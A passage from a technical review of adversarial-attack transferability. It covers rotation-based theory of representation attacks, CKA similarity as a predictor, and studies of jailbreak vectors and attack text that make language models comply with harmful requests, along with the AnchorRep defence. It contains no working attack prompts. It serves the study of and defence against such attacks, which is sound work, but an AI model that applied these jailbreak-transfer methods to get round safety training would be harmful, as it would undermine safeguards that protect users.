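| Rotation by 180° | 5 | −5 |
| Multiplication by 10 | 50 | 50 |

In the last row, the target's representation has a tenth of the scale of the surrogate's, so the same perturbation is ten times as large relative to it. In general the rise is w̃ · δ. This is the first-order formula for transfer applied at an inner layer, with the target's readout weights in place of its loss gradient. The formula involves only the part of the target after the attacked layer.

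### The transfer ratio under a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The most effective perturbation of length ε against the surrogate is εw/‖w‖. They define the transfer ratio R as the rise in the target's output divided by the rise in the surrogate's:

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. Since Qw points in a uniformly random direction, R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's H coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so R² averages 1/H. The average size of R is a little below 1/√H, at about √(2/(πH)).

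Quadrupling H therefore halves the typical transfer ratio. One of the paper's headings describes the harm as falling exponentially with H, but that is true only of the chance of strong transfer. For any t between 0 and 1,

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

The table applies both formulas to the width of a ResNet-18's last stage and the widths of the language models in the study.

| H | Typical size of R | Chance that R is at least 0.1 in size |
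|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.035 | At most 1 in 6 |
| 2,048 | 0.018 | At most 1 in 14,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | At most 1 in 390 million |
| 5,120 | 0.011 | At most 1 in 65 billion |

R is also as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the perturbation moves the target's output in the wrong direction for the attacker. With H = 4,096 and a typical ratio, the attacker would need a perturbation about 80 times as long to do the same harm, and it would work only if R were positive.

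### What the setting implies for layer norms

Gupta and colleagues do not discuss operator norms, but one can infer from their setting that the operator norms of layers alone do not determine whether either kind of attack transfers.

In a representation attack on a surrogate with a linear layer, let W be the layer's matrix and w the readout weights. The target has the matrix Q⁻¹W and the readout weights Qᵀw. If Q is a rotation, every layer keeps its singular values, so the layer norms and their product are the same in both networks. But the attack transfers fully if Q is the identity, at about 1% of its strength for a typical random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, and with the opposite sign if Q reverses w.

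A ReLU after the layer would break this equivalence, because it treats each unit separately. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), the only invertible matrices that can pass through a ReLU are those that reorder the units and rescale each by a positive factor. Reordering is enough for the counterexample. With readout weights of (2, −1, −1), a perturbation of (2, −1, −1) raises the surrogate's output by 6. If the target has the same units with the first two swapped, its readout weights are (−1, 2, −1), and the same perturbation lowers its output by 3. The two networks still have the same layer norms and compute the same function. For readout weights that average zero, a random reordering gives a transfer ratio with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√(H − 1), almost the same as for a random rotation.

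In a transformer, the rotation itself leaves the function unchanged. Each block reads from and adds to a shared vector, the residual stream, and many language models divide this vector by its typical size before a block reads it. A rotation does not change that size, so the next weights can undo the rotation. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a language model rotated in this way gives identical outputs for any input. The compression methods *SliceGPT* (2024) and *QuaRot* (2024) rely on the same fact. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that this kind of normalisation allows a rotation combined with a single scale factor, but not the stretching of individual directions.

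Training may produce such rotations. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that the residual streams of independently trained transformers differ by an essentially uniform random rotation, which is the assumption behind the transfer ratio. The largest model tested was Pythia-70m, a small language model. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied evidence that individual coordinates of trained transformers carry special significance. They provisionally traced the effect to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its steps separately for each coordinate. If so, the rotation between two trained models should tend to map special coordinates to special coordinates, so it would not be completely random.

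For input attacks, the counterexample is the rescaling from the VGG-16 example, which multiplies one ReLU layer by a factor and divides the next by the same factor. This changes each layer's norm but not the product of the norms. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes a rescaling in which each hidden unit has its own factor, and this changes the product too. The four networks below all compute the same function, and each has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs.

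| W₁ | W₂ | Norm of W₁ | Norm of W₂ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| diag(10, 10) | diag(0.1, 0.1) | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| diag(10, 1) | diag(0.1, 1) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| diag(10, 0.1) | diag(0.1, 10) | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Input attacks transfer perfectly between any two of these networks, although the product of their layers' operator norms varies by a factor of 100. The norms do affect representation attacks on these networks. When the first hidden unit is active, adding 1 to it raises the first output by 1 in the first network and by 0.1 in the others.

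*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for bounds on how much a network's output changes when its weights change. Such bounds can become arbitrarily loose under rescaling if they use ordinary norms of the weights. Gonon and colleagues instead use the products of the weights along each path from an input to an output. Each of the four networks in the table has two paths with non-zero weights, and the weights along each path multiply to 1. Path products would remove the arbitrary scale from a predictor of transfer, but their sum would still measure only size. For example, the path products of diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3) both add up to 4.

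### Whether training fixes the scale

The rescaling argument may matter less in practice than in theory, because researchers don't multiply the layers of a trained network by random factors before measuring them. Weight decay, for instance, penalises the sum of the squared weights and so favours one rescaled version over the others. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights of length 10 and outgoing weights of length 0.1. They add 100.01 to the penalty. If both lengths were 1, the unit would compute the same function and add 2. *PathProx* (2022) proves that the two lengths must be equal for every such unit when the penalised loss is at a minimum.

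Training also tends to equalise whole layers. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that when adjacent linear layers are trained by gradient descent with very small steps and weight decay, the difference between W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁W₁ᵀ shrinks exponentially to zero. The two layers therefore approach the same non-zero singular values, and so the same spectral norm. Without weight decay, layers that start out unbalanced stay unbalanced.

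*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) reports an experiment on a three-layer ReLU network that started with small weights and layers of about equal norm. After 10,000 training steps, the squared Frobenius norms of the three layers (the sum of each layer's squared weights) were 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68.

Layer norms could therefore provide some information about the function of networks trained with the same recipe, and they may correlate with the transfer of input attacks. The gains Wang and Farnia obtained by capping the surrogate's norms are compatible with this. The correlation is less likely to hold between recipes, because differences in initial scale, number of training steps or use of batch normalisation can shift the norms.

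However, balancing does not determine the rotation. A rotated network has exactly the same sum of squared weights, so the weight decay penalty does not depend on the rotation. Even if training fixes the scale completely, an attacker can't use layer norms to predict whether a representation attack will transfer.

### Image classifiers that differ only in seed

For their first experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, varying only the random seed. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that made networks assign them to a different, chosen class. They tried this on the images and on the activations at four inner layers, optimising each perturbation against one, three, five or seven networks and testing it on the rest.

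The input attacks succeeded about as often on the other networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less often. The representation attacks were just as effective as the input attacks on the surrogates but hardly worked on the other networks. Perturbations at the first of the four layers sometimes transferred a little, possibly because the networks' representations had not diverged much at that layer.

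Raising the perturbation limit made the representation attacks stronger on the surrogates but did not improve transfer, and neither did optimising against more networks. Both results fit the theory, because if each network has its own random readout direction, a perturbation that works on seven of them has no particular relation to the eighth.

The comparison is fairly clean because the networks share their architecture, training data and task. The experiment is small, however, with one source class per perturbation, and its perturbation limits were large, ranging from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit would be about eight times the 8/255 that many other studies allow. The high transfer rate of the input attacks therefore does not show how well subtle perturbations would transfer.

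### Language models of equal width

A representation attack on one model can be tried on another only if their activations have the same number of dimensions. Gupta and colleagues therefore grouped eight language models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families by width: 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120. They optimised a sequence of vectors, fed into a model where word vectors normally go, to make it comply with harmful requests. They then gave the same vectors to the other models in the group. GPT-4.1-mini rated each response from 1 to 5 for how helpful it was to someone with harmful intent.

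Gupta and colleagues optimised each vector against one model, and the vectors rarely raised the score of any other. They attacked each model five times, and success varied widely between runs even on the attacked model. A failure to transfer means little when the attack barely worked on that model, so only the runs that succeeded there are informative.

For text attacks, a type of input attack, the 2025 comparison relied on a 2023 experiment by Zou and colleagues. In that experiment, text optimised on an open model raised the harmfulness score of several commercial models of that time by about 24%. The two sets of results come from different models and methods, so the contrast is less well controlled than the one between the image classifiers.

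### Text and images in vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack more directly in 16 vision-language models from one suite. Each model has a vision encoder that turns an image into vectors, a projector that converts the vectors into a form the language model accepts, and the language model. The researchers optimised text attacks on two models at a time and tested them on the other 14, without giving the models any images.

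The text attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time on some of the other models and never on others. Transfer seemed stronger to models built on the same family of language model, while the choice of vision encoder made little difference. Schaeffer and colleagues had found little or no transfer of image attacks within the same suite, even after optimising an image against eight models at once.

Gupta and colleagues explain this by treating an image as a representation attack on the language model. All the models receive text as words, but each has its own projector that turns an image into activations.

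The theory does not strictly support this step. An image is also an input, so if two vision-language models computed the same function of images, every image attack would transfer between them. The failures therefore show that these models respond differently to the same altered image. Image attacks transfer between image classifiers even though each classifier has its own inner layers. A model-specific representation is therefore not enough to block transfer, and the models' overall functions must differ too. Gupta and colleagues suggest that separately trained projectors are incompatible with one another in a way that language models are not.

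A further experiment supports the idea that the projectors are responsible. Gupta and colleagues optimised perturbations of the projector's output vectors, using only the language model that follows, and these attacks did transfer to other models.

In the formula, the effect of a representation attack depends on the target's layers after the attacked point, not on the layers that produced the activations. The attack can therefore transfer between two models with incompatible projectors if their language models respond to the perturbation in the same way. This is compatible with the similarity measurements, which used 100 CIFAR-10 images. No two models had similar activations immediately after the projector, but models that shared a language model had highly similar activations by its last layer.

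### Thirteen versions of one language model

The most direct evidence for the role of alignment comes from closely related models. Gupta and colleagues continued training a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on three datasets for up to 800 steps. Saving a copy every 200 steps gave them 13 versions, including the original.

Representation attacks transferred consistently between these versions, and many worked as well on another version as on the one Gupta and colleagues had optimised them for. This held both for copies from the same training run and for copies trained on different datasets.

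The 2025 comparison measured the alignment of each pair of models by giving both models the same 100 texts and computing the average cosine between their activations. It also computed CKA, a similarity score that does not change when one model's activations are rotated.

| Pair of models | Average cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the 13 versions | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 |
| Two independently developed models | Below 0.05 | From about 0.4 to 0.99 |

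The cosine separates the model pairs that show transfer from those that don't. CKA does not always do so, since some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99. This is expected if independent models have similar representations in different coordinates.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment, because the 13 versions also have nearly the same weights and probably compute nearly the same function. Attacking an exactly rotated copy of one language model would separate the effect of alignment from that of a shared function, because the rotation would change only the coordinates. Gupta and colleagues mentioned randomly permuting a model's weights as a possible defence but did not test it.

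The 2025 paper describes geometric alignment as one sufficient condition for representation attacks to transfer, and leaves open whether others exist. A 2026 version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, adds experiments on ImageNet classifiers and calls alignment the deciding mechanism. The 13 versions better support the weaker 2025 claim, because they show transfer where alignment is high but do not rule out transfer by other means.

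Gupta and colleagues list several limits of their work. Real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, for instance because of their initial weights and the order of their training data. The attacks on language models were unstable, which weakens the conclusions about those models. The experiments on vision-language models cover only designs with a separate projector, not models trained on images and text together from the start. The similarity measures are heuristics, and nobody has proved that they capture what determines transfer.

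### Fitting the rotation

If two language models differ mainly by a rotation, one can estimate the rotation from their activations on the same texts. In November 2026, Cheng, Liu and colleagues tested in *Plato's Key* whether one language model can then use another's hidden state. A model that reads "The capital of Germany is" answers "Berlin". The researchers took a second model's activations at the word "France", transformed them, and substituted them for the first model's activations at "Germany". They counted a success if the answer changed to "Paris".

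The transformation subtracted the average activation, applied a rotation and one scale factor, and then added the receiving model's average. The researchers computed it directly from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall. They tested it on 20 pairs drawn from 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, using facts about subjects not used in the fitting.

| Activations put into the receiving model | Median success rate (%) |
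|---|---|
| The receiving model's own, from the other subject | 55 |
| Another model's, after the fitted rotation and scale | 41 |

The rate with the fitted map ranged from 34% to 46% across the 20 pairs. Controls, including random rotations, never exceeded 2.2%. A more flexible linear map did significantly better than the rotation in only one pair and significantly worse in 11. A different rule for setting the scale gave significantly worse results in 13 pairs, so the size of the transplanted activations matters as well as their direction. But the size is set by one parameter, while a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters.

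Cheng and colleagues tested the recall of facts and did not try to transfer an attack, but their experiment suggests that the coordinates of independent language models are more closely related than a cosine below 0.05 implies. The random rotation in the theory of Gupta and colleagues models an attacker who does not know Q. An attacker who could estimate Q would avoid the tiny transfer ratios in the table, but would need activations from the target to make the estimate.

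Murphy and Brostow came closer to the theory because they compared directions of influence instead of activations. For each word, they computed the direction at an inner layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. This direction corresponds to w in the setting of Gupta and colleagues. For each of 56 pairings of language models from different families, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to map the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other.

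They then steered the receiving model along a rotated direction and measured how its preferences among 2,499 other words changed. These changes correlated with those caused by the model's own direction for the word, with a rank correlation of 0.78 at middle layers and 0.72 at late layers. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation's correlations were about 92% as high.

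The agreement was much weaker between language models and image classifiers trained without any text. A rotated direction from a language model raised the score of the intended class only 23% as much as the classifier's own direction did.

Other attempts to move hidden states between language models have been less successful. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network to translate the states of one model into those of another. In three pairs of models, the correct state was the closest of 20 candidates to the translated state in 45% to 50% of cases, against 5% by chance. But when Cárdenas Piepereit put the translated states into the receiving model as it generated text, the output moved towards the right question in only one pair, with a success rate of 23.3% over 30 trials, against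 0% for a control.

Cárdenas Piepereit concluded that similar hidden states do not reliably predict whether one model can use another model's hidden states. The negative results could also come from the method. Cárdenas Piepereit always swapped at the middle layer, whereas Cheng and colleagues used separate validation facts to choose the layers for each pair. Cheng and colleagues also found that a trained neural network did significantly worse than the simple rotation in 11 of 20 pairs.

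## Studies that predict transfer from representation similarity

A cosine between two networks' activations makes sense only if the layers have the same width, which excludes most pairs of separately designed networks. Researchers therefore often compare how each network arranges the same inputs, for instance whether both place cats closer to dogs than to trucks. The usual measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. CKA requires no attacks or labels, so it would be a convenient predictor of transfer if it worked.

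### What linear CKA measures

Suppose both networks process the same n inputs. Let X hold the activations of a layer in one network, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y hold the activations of a layer in the other. After subtracting the average from each column, compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the first network's activations for inputs i and j, so it is large when that network represents the two inputs alike. Linear CKA is

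CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. This is the cosine between K and L, treated as two long lists of numbers. Both matrices have n rows and n columns, so the layers can have different widths.

The table shows the activations of three small networks for four images.

| Image | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1) | (−10, 20) | (1, 2) |
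| Dog | (2, −1) | (10, 20) | (1, −2) |
| Car | (−2, 1) | (−10, −20) | (−1, 2) |
| Truck | (−2, −1) | (10, −20) | (−1, −2) |

The cat's inner products with the cat, dog, car and truck are 5, 3, −3 and −5 in network A and 5, −3, 3 and −5 in network C. The other rows of K and L contain the same numbers in a different order, so the CKA of A and C is (25 − 9 − 9 + 25) / (25 + 9 + 9 + 25), or 0.47.

Network B's representation is network A's rotated by 90° and scaled up tenfold, so their CKA is exactly 1. In general, if Y = cXQ for a rotation Q and a number c, then L = c²XQQᵀXᵀ = c²K, and the factor c² cancels in CKA.

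A perturbation of the activations can still fail to transfer from A to B when their similarity score is 1. Suppose network A answers "animal" when its first activation is positive. Adding (−3, 0) to the cat's activations moves them from (2, 1) to (−1, 1), which A classifies as a vehicle. In network B, the second activation separates animals from vehicles. The same perturbation moves the cat from (−10, 20) to (−13, 20), which B still classifies as an animal. This is the rotation argument of Gupta and colleagues.

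Input attacks can also transfer between networks with a low CKA score. Network C is network A with the first activation halved and the second doubled. If C's later weights compensate, the two networks compute the same function of the image, so every input attack transfers between them even though their CKA is 0.47. A high score does not guarantee that input attacks transfer, because CKA is usually computed from activations on unaltered images, while an attack depends on how the network responds to small changes to those images.

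CKA is also almost unrelated to operator norms. Multiplying a layer's weights by ten multiplies its operator norm by ten but leaves its CKA with any other layer unchanged.

### Twenty image classifiers

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested CKA as a predictor of transfer on 20 convolutional networks from a standard software library. For each pair of networks, they computed CKA between every layer of one and every layer of the other, then averaged all the values into a single score.

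The scores had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. They ranged from 0.32, for a VGG11 and a DenseNet201, to 0.57, for the two small networks SqueezeNet and MNASNet. Scores for individual pairs of layers ranged from 0.02 to 0.99. The average includes comparisons of one network's first layers with the other's last layers, which pulls the score of every pair of networks towards the middle. Klause and Bunzel also averaged only over layers at similar relative depths. That widened the range to 0.40–0.75 but did not significantly improve the predictions.

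They then tested 14 attacks, counting targeted and untargeted versions separately. Untargeted iterative gradient attacks succeeded on other networks 46% of the time on average (standard deviation 19 points), and untargeted single-step attacks 64% (standard deviation 22 points). Ten of the attacks had averages of 89% to 94% and varied by only 3 to 6 points. Oddly, targeted gradient attacks succeeded more often than untargeted ones, although targeted attacks are normally harder, and many attacks did better on other networks than the average of 87% on the networks they were made for. The success measure may therefore include errors that have little to do with transfer.

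For each surrogate and attack, Klause and Bunzel correlated similarity with the success rate on the other 19 networks. They report a possible relationship for AlexNet, the VGG networks and the DenseNets, and none for the ResNets and RegNets. No attack showed a consistent correlation across surrogates. They used absolute values, so a surrogate whose examples transferred better to less similar networks also counted as evidence of a relationship. With 20 surrogates and 14 attacks, there are 280 correlations of each type, and about 14 of them would exceed 0.46 by chance alone. Some of the highest values came from AlexNet, whose success rates on the other networks differed by only 7 points.

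The range of CKA is so narrow that the experiment would miss even a real relationship. Suppose that transfer rose by 50 percentage points between a CKA of 0 and a CKA of 1. One standard deviation of CKA would then change the transfer rate by 2.5 points. If the rate has a standard deviation of 19 points, as for the untargeted iterative attack, the correlation would be about 0.13, far too small to detect with 19 targets. If CKA had a standard deviation of 0.2, the same effect would give a correlation of about 0.47. The experiment therefore shows only that this score predicts transfer poorly among these networks, not that representation similarity is useless.

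### The decision tree

Klause and Bunzel also trained a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no splits) to predict the success rate from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. They trained it on a random 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. In the table, a prediction counts as accurate if it falls within one percentage point of the true rate. The last column compares the tree's squared error with that of always guessing the average, and is negative where the tree did worse.

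| Attacks | Accurate predictions (%) | Reduction in squared error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, targeted | 96.1 | 99.0 |
| Black-box, untargeted | 73.7 | 95.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | 71.1 | 94.3 |
| White-box, targeted | 2.9 | −15.4 |
| White-box, untargeted | 3.5 | −33.7 |
| All, targeted | 8.1 | −1.8 |
| All, untargeted | 3.6 | −24.8 |

The accuracy of over 90% thus applies to two groups of targeted attacks whose success rates hardly varied. Low variation alone does not explain this accuracy, since a tree trained on all the attacks with little variation was accurate only about a third of the time. The tree may also have relied on the number of layers, which probably identifies most of the 20 networks. Because a random split puts the same networks in the training and test data, the tree could learn that SqueezeNet resists transferred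 attacks and RegNet does not, without using similarity. Training a tree on the layer counts alone, or testing it on networks absent from the training data, would show whether this happened, but Klause and Bunzel report neither.

Their other results suggest that transfer success depends on the target network. Average success across all attacks ranged from 68% on SqueezeNet to 87% on the largest RegNet. Small networks tended to be good surrogates but difficult targets, an asymmetry that a symmetric score such as CKA cannot capture. SqueezeNet's closest match by CKA was MNASNet, yet transfer between them was among the lowest.

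Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, built a testing procedure on this work. They advise an organisation to attack its own network from at least one surrogate with a high CKA and one with a low CKA, then estimate the overall risk by regression. They suggest counting a CKA above about 0.55 as high and below about 0.35 as low, and adjusting these thresholds by experiment. Among the 20 networks, these values lie two standard deviations above and below the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about four of the 190 pairs would score above the upper threshold and about four below the lower one, so most networks would lack at least one of the two surrogates.

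Cox and Bunzel ran no new experiment. They say the earlier study demonstrated that CKA is effective for estimating black-box success rates, but that study's mixed results don't support so strong a claim. Using varied surrogates is still sensible advice, since Zheng and colleagues obtained stronger attacks by combining different types of network.

### Scores for unrelated networks

Another problem with CKA is that networks with nothing in common do not score zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) proved in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected overlap between two unrelated representations grows with their widths. For random activations that vary equally in all d directions, CKA over n inputs is about d / (n + d). That is 0.05 for a width of 512 and 10,000 inputs, and 0.98 for a width of 4,096 and 100 inputs.

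Gupta and colleagues found high CKA scores between some independently developed language models, but they used only 100 texts, which may have inflated the scores. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions than they have dimensions, which reduces this inflation, and some versions of CKA correct for it. Still, a high score from so few inputs is weak evidence of similarity on its own.

Depth also inflates similarity scores in the many studies that compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. The best of 10,000 chance scores (from two 100-layer networks) tends to be higher than the best of 100 (from two 10-layer networks), so deeper networks look more alike. Klause and Bunzel averaged over layers, so their scores don't have this bias.

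As a remedy, Gröger and colleagues propose shuffling the inputs of one network, so that its activations for a cat might be paired with the other network's activations for a truck. They recompute the similarity score for many shuffles and set the calibrated score to zero unless the real score exceeds almost all the shuffled ones. If a study searches for the best-matching layers and reports their score, they repeat that search for every shuffle.

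They used this to re-examine the claim that neural networks become more alike as they grow, even when some process images and others text. After calibration, the trend largely disappeared for measures of overall structure such as CKA. It remained for measures that compare each input's nearest neighbours, whose chance level is only about k / (n − 1) when each input has k neighbours. Gröger and colleagues did not test whether calibration improves predictions of transfer, but their result gives a reason to trust neighbour-based measures more than raw CKA when the networks differ in size.

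### Language models within and across families

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He studied whether prompts that make one language model comply with harmful requests do the same to another. They gave 10,000 harmless prompts to 20 openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour relations they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. With 100 neighbours among 10,000 prompts, unrelated models would score about 0.01 or less.

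They measured transfer on a fixed set of 10,329 adversarial prompts, with ten responses per prompt from each model. The outcome is an AUROC, the probability that a prompt that worked on the target scored higher on the surrogate than one that did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures whether two models are vulnerable to the same prompts, so it can be high even if very few prompts work on the target.

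Very similar models never had weak transfer, but transfer between dissimilar models ranged from weak to strong. High similarity therefore seems to be a good sign that prompts will transfer, but low similarity doesn't reliably rule it out. Similarity predicts transfer better than chance, though Angell and colleagues give no correlation coefficient in the main text. They chose to compare models at the layer where similarity best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would for new models.

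The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there are only six of these, and three are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Closely related models are likely to be similar and to share weaknesses for many reasons, including common training data.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models within and across three families, excluding outliers, which helps to separate the effect of similarity from that of family membership. It measured CKA at the middle layer on harmful prompts, and how well attack text optimised on one model worked on another. The rank correlation between CKA and transfer was +0.91 within families and −0.34 across them, so more similar models from different families tended to have less transfer. Three other similarity measures gave the same pattern, with correlations of +0.57 to +0.74 within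 families and −0.30 to −0.69 across them.

The correlation within families is the best evidence here that representation similarity adds something to knowing a model's family. However, it is based on few independent cases, since the 13 models form only 78 pairs and each model appears in 12 of them. The negative correlation across families is harder to reconcile with Wertheizer and colleagues' view that shared geometry governs transfer between models. Differences in the targets' safety training could have outweighed similarity. Whatever the reason, an attacker without a model from the target's family could not have used CKA to choose a surrogate, except by picking the least similar model.

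### Pushing representations apart

An experiment that changes similarity and then measures transfer would be stronger evidence than a correlation. AnchorRep, a defence for language models, looks like such an experiment. It trains a small add-on that lowers the CKA between the model's representations of harmful prompts and those of a fixed second model. The training also includes four other terms, one of them optional, that teach the model to refuse harmful prompts and keep its other behaviour intact. On Mistral, the success rate of transferred attacks fell from 36% to about 1%, and it was at most 1.1% on all five models tested.

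The causal claim depends on an experiment in which Wertheizer and colleagues changed the weight of the CKA term and kept the other weights fixed. The table gives the results for Mistral. The last column is the change, in percentage points, in how often the model refused harmless requests.

| Weight of the CKA term | CKA with the anchor on harmful prompts | Success of transferred attacks (%) | Change in needless refusals |
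|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.576 | 0.0 | +32.4 |
| 0.18 | 0.541 | 0.0 | +76.4 |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 0.277 | 1.1 | +4.1 |
| 1.4 | 0.198 | 0.5 | +49.0 |

Transfer fell to zero even when the CKA term had zero weight, and the two settings with the highest similarity had the least transfer. The experiment therefore does not show that separating the representations stopped the attacks. In one passage, Wertheizer and colleagues describe the run without the CKA term as if it used only that term, but they list the term's weight as zero. The most direct explanation is that the terms that encourage refusal stopped the attacks, while a moderate CKA term kept the model from refusing too much.

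They also report that the CKA term alone brings the success rate close to zero but degrades ordinary answers. A model that produces degraded text will comply with fewer requests of any kind, so this is weak evidence about geometry. The defence also lowered the success of attacks made directly on the defended model in 21 of 25 tests. Since the model became harder to attack in general, one would expect less transfer to it even if its similarity to other models played no role. A cleaner test would hold a model's vulnerability to direct attacks fixed while changing its similarity to the surrogate.

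### Transfer as a measure of similarity

In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2024), Hwang, Han and colleagues used transfer to measure how similar two networks are, rather than predicting transfer from similarity. They crafted adversarial examples on each network from the images that both classify correctly, and averaged the two transfer rates. Their score is the natural logarithm of that average in per cent, so perfect transfer in both directions gives log 100, or 4.61.

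This score measures transfer itself, so it cannot show that similarity predicts transfer, but it does show which known properties of two networks go with higher transfer. Hwang and colleagues compared 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%, using a 50-step attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They also retrained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, in several ways. The percentages in brackets are the average scores converted back into typical transfer rates.

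| What differs between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as learning rate and weight decay | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method, such as data augmentation | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average over the 69 different architectures was 2.73, or about 15%. Whether two networks share an architecture and a training method is thus already a strong predictor. Hwang and colleagues fitted a model to 13 design features and found that the basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, influenced the score most, followed by the design of the input layer.

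Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that adversarial examples can transfer poorly even between models with the same architecture. With perturbations limited to 4/255, examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and examples made on the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

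They also compared adversarially trained versions of four architectures, using the loss gradient with respect to the image instead of representations. They replaced each gradient value with its sign (+1 or −1), or with 0 if it was tiny, and computed the cosine between two networks' maps. The similarity was close to zero for any pair that included an ordinary network and clearly positive for pairs of adversarially trained ones. The table shows the percentage of examples from a simple iterative attack, under the same limit, that fooled each adversarially trained network.

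| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B | 7.4 | 1.6 | 42.0 | 5.4 |
| Swin-B | 7.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 32.4 |

Transfer averaged 5.8% across the twelve pairs of different adversarially trained networks. Examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary versions of the other three architectures 2.8% of the time, so transfer is higher within the adversarially trained group but still rare. The paper's subtitle, a warning that one breach exposes the whole family, overstates this result. Transfer depended more on the target than on the surrogate, averaging 9.8% to ViT-B and 1.7% to ConvNeXt-B.

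The similarity maps did not predict transfer at larger perturbations. At a limit of 16/255, examples from the adversarially trained Swin-B fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time, although its map had almost no similarity to theirs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute such results to general distortion of the image. Another possible reason is that the adversarially trained network is smoother, since smoother surrogates often give better transfer.

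The subtitle better fits their experiment on purifiers, which try to remove perturbations from an image before a classifier sees it. Adversarial examples made with one surrogate purifier transferred to eight others at rates of 58% to 96%. Every system used the same ResNet-50 classifier after the purifier, which may explain much of the transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that examples made with a weak purifier rarely succeed against strong ones, so sharing a classifier does not guarantee transfer.

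### Sixty detectors with known histories

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured the effects of architecture and training separately. They trained 60 detectors to classify images of people as real or manipulated, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. They crafted adversarial examples on each detector with two attacks, limiting perturbations to 8/255, and tested them on the other 59, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs per attack.

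A simple average could mislead, because pairs that share one property may share others. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared pairs that differed in only one respect. For example, to estimate the effect of a shared design, they held the pretraining and training images of both surrogate and target fixed and compared pairs with the same design to pairs with different designs. The table gives the resulting gains in transfer, in percentage points, for two attacks. AutoAttack combines several attacks, and the other optimises each example over random rotations, shifts and noise.

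| Property that surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | Attack with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Type of network (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight gains are statistically significant and large relative to the average success rate over all pairs, which was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the other attack. The order of importance changes with the attack, so no fixed similarity score for a pair of networks could rank transfer correctly for both attacks. However, Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once, so they did not measure the variation between training runs.

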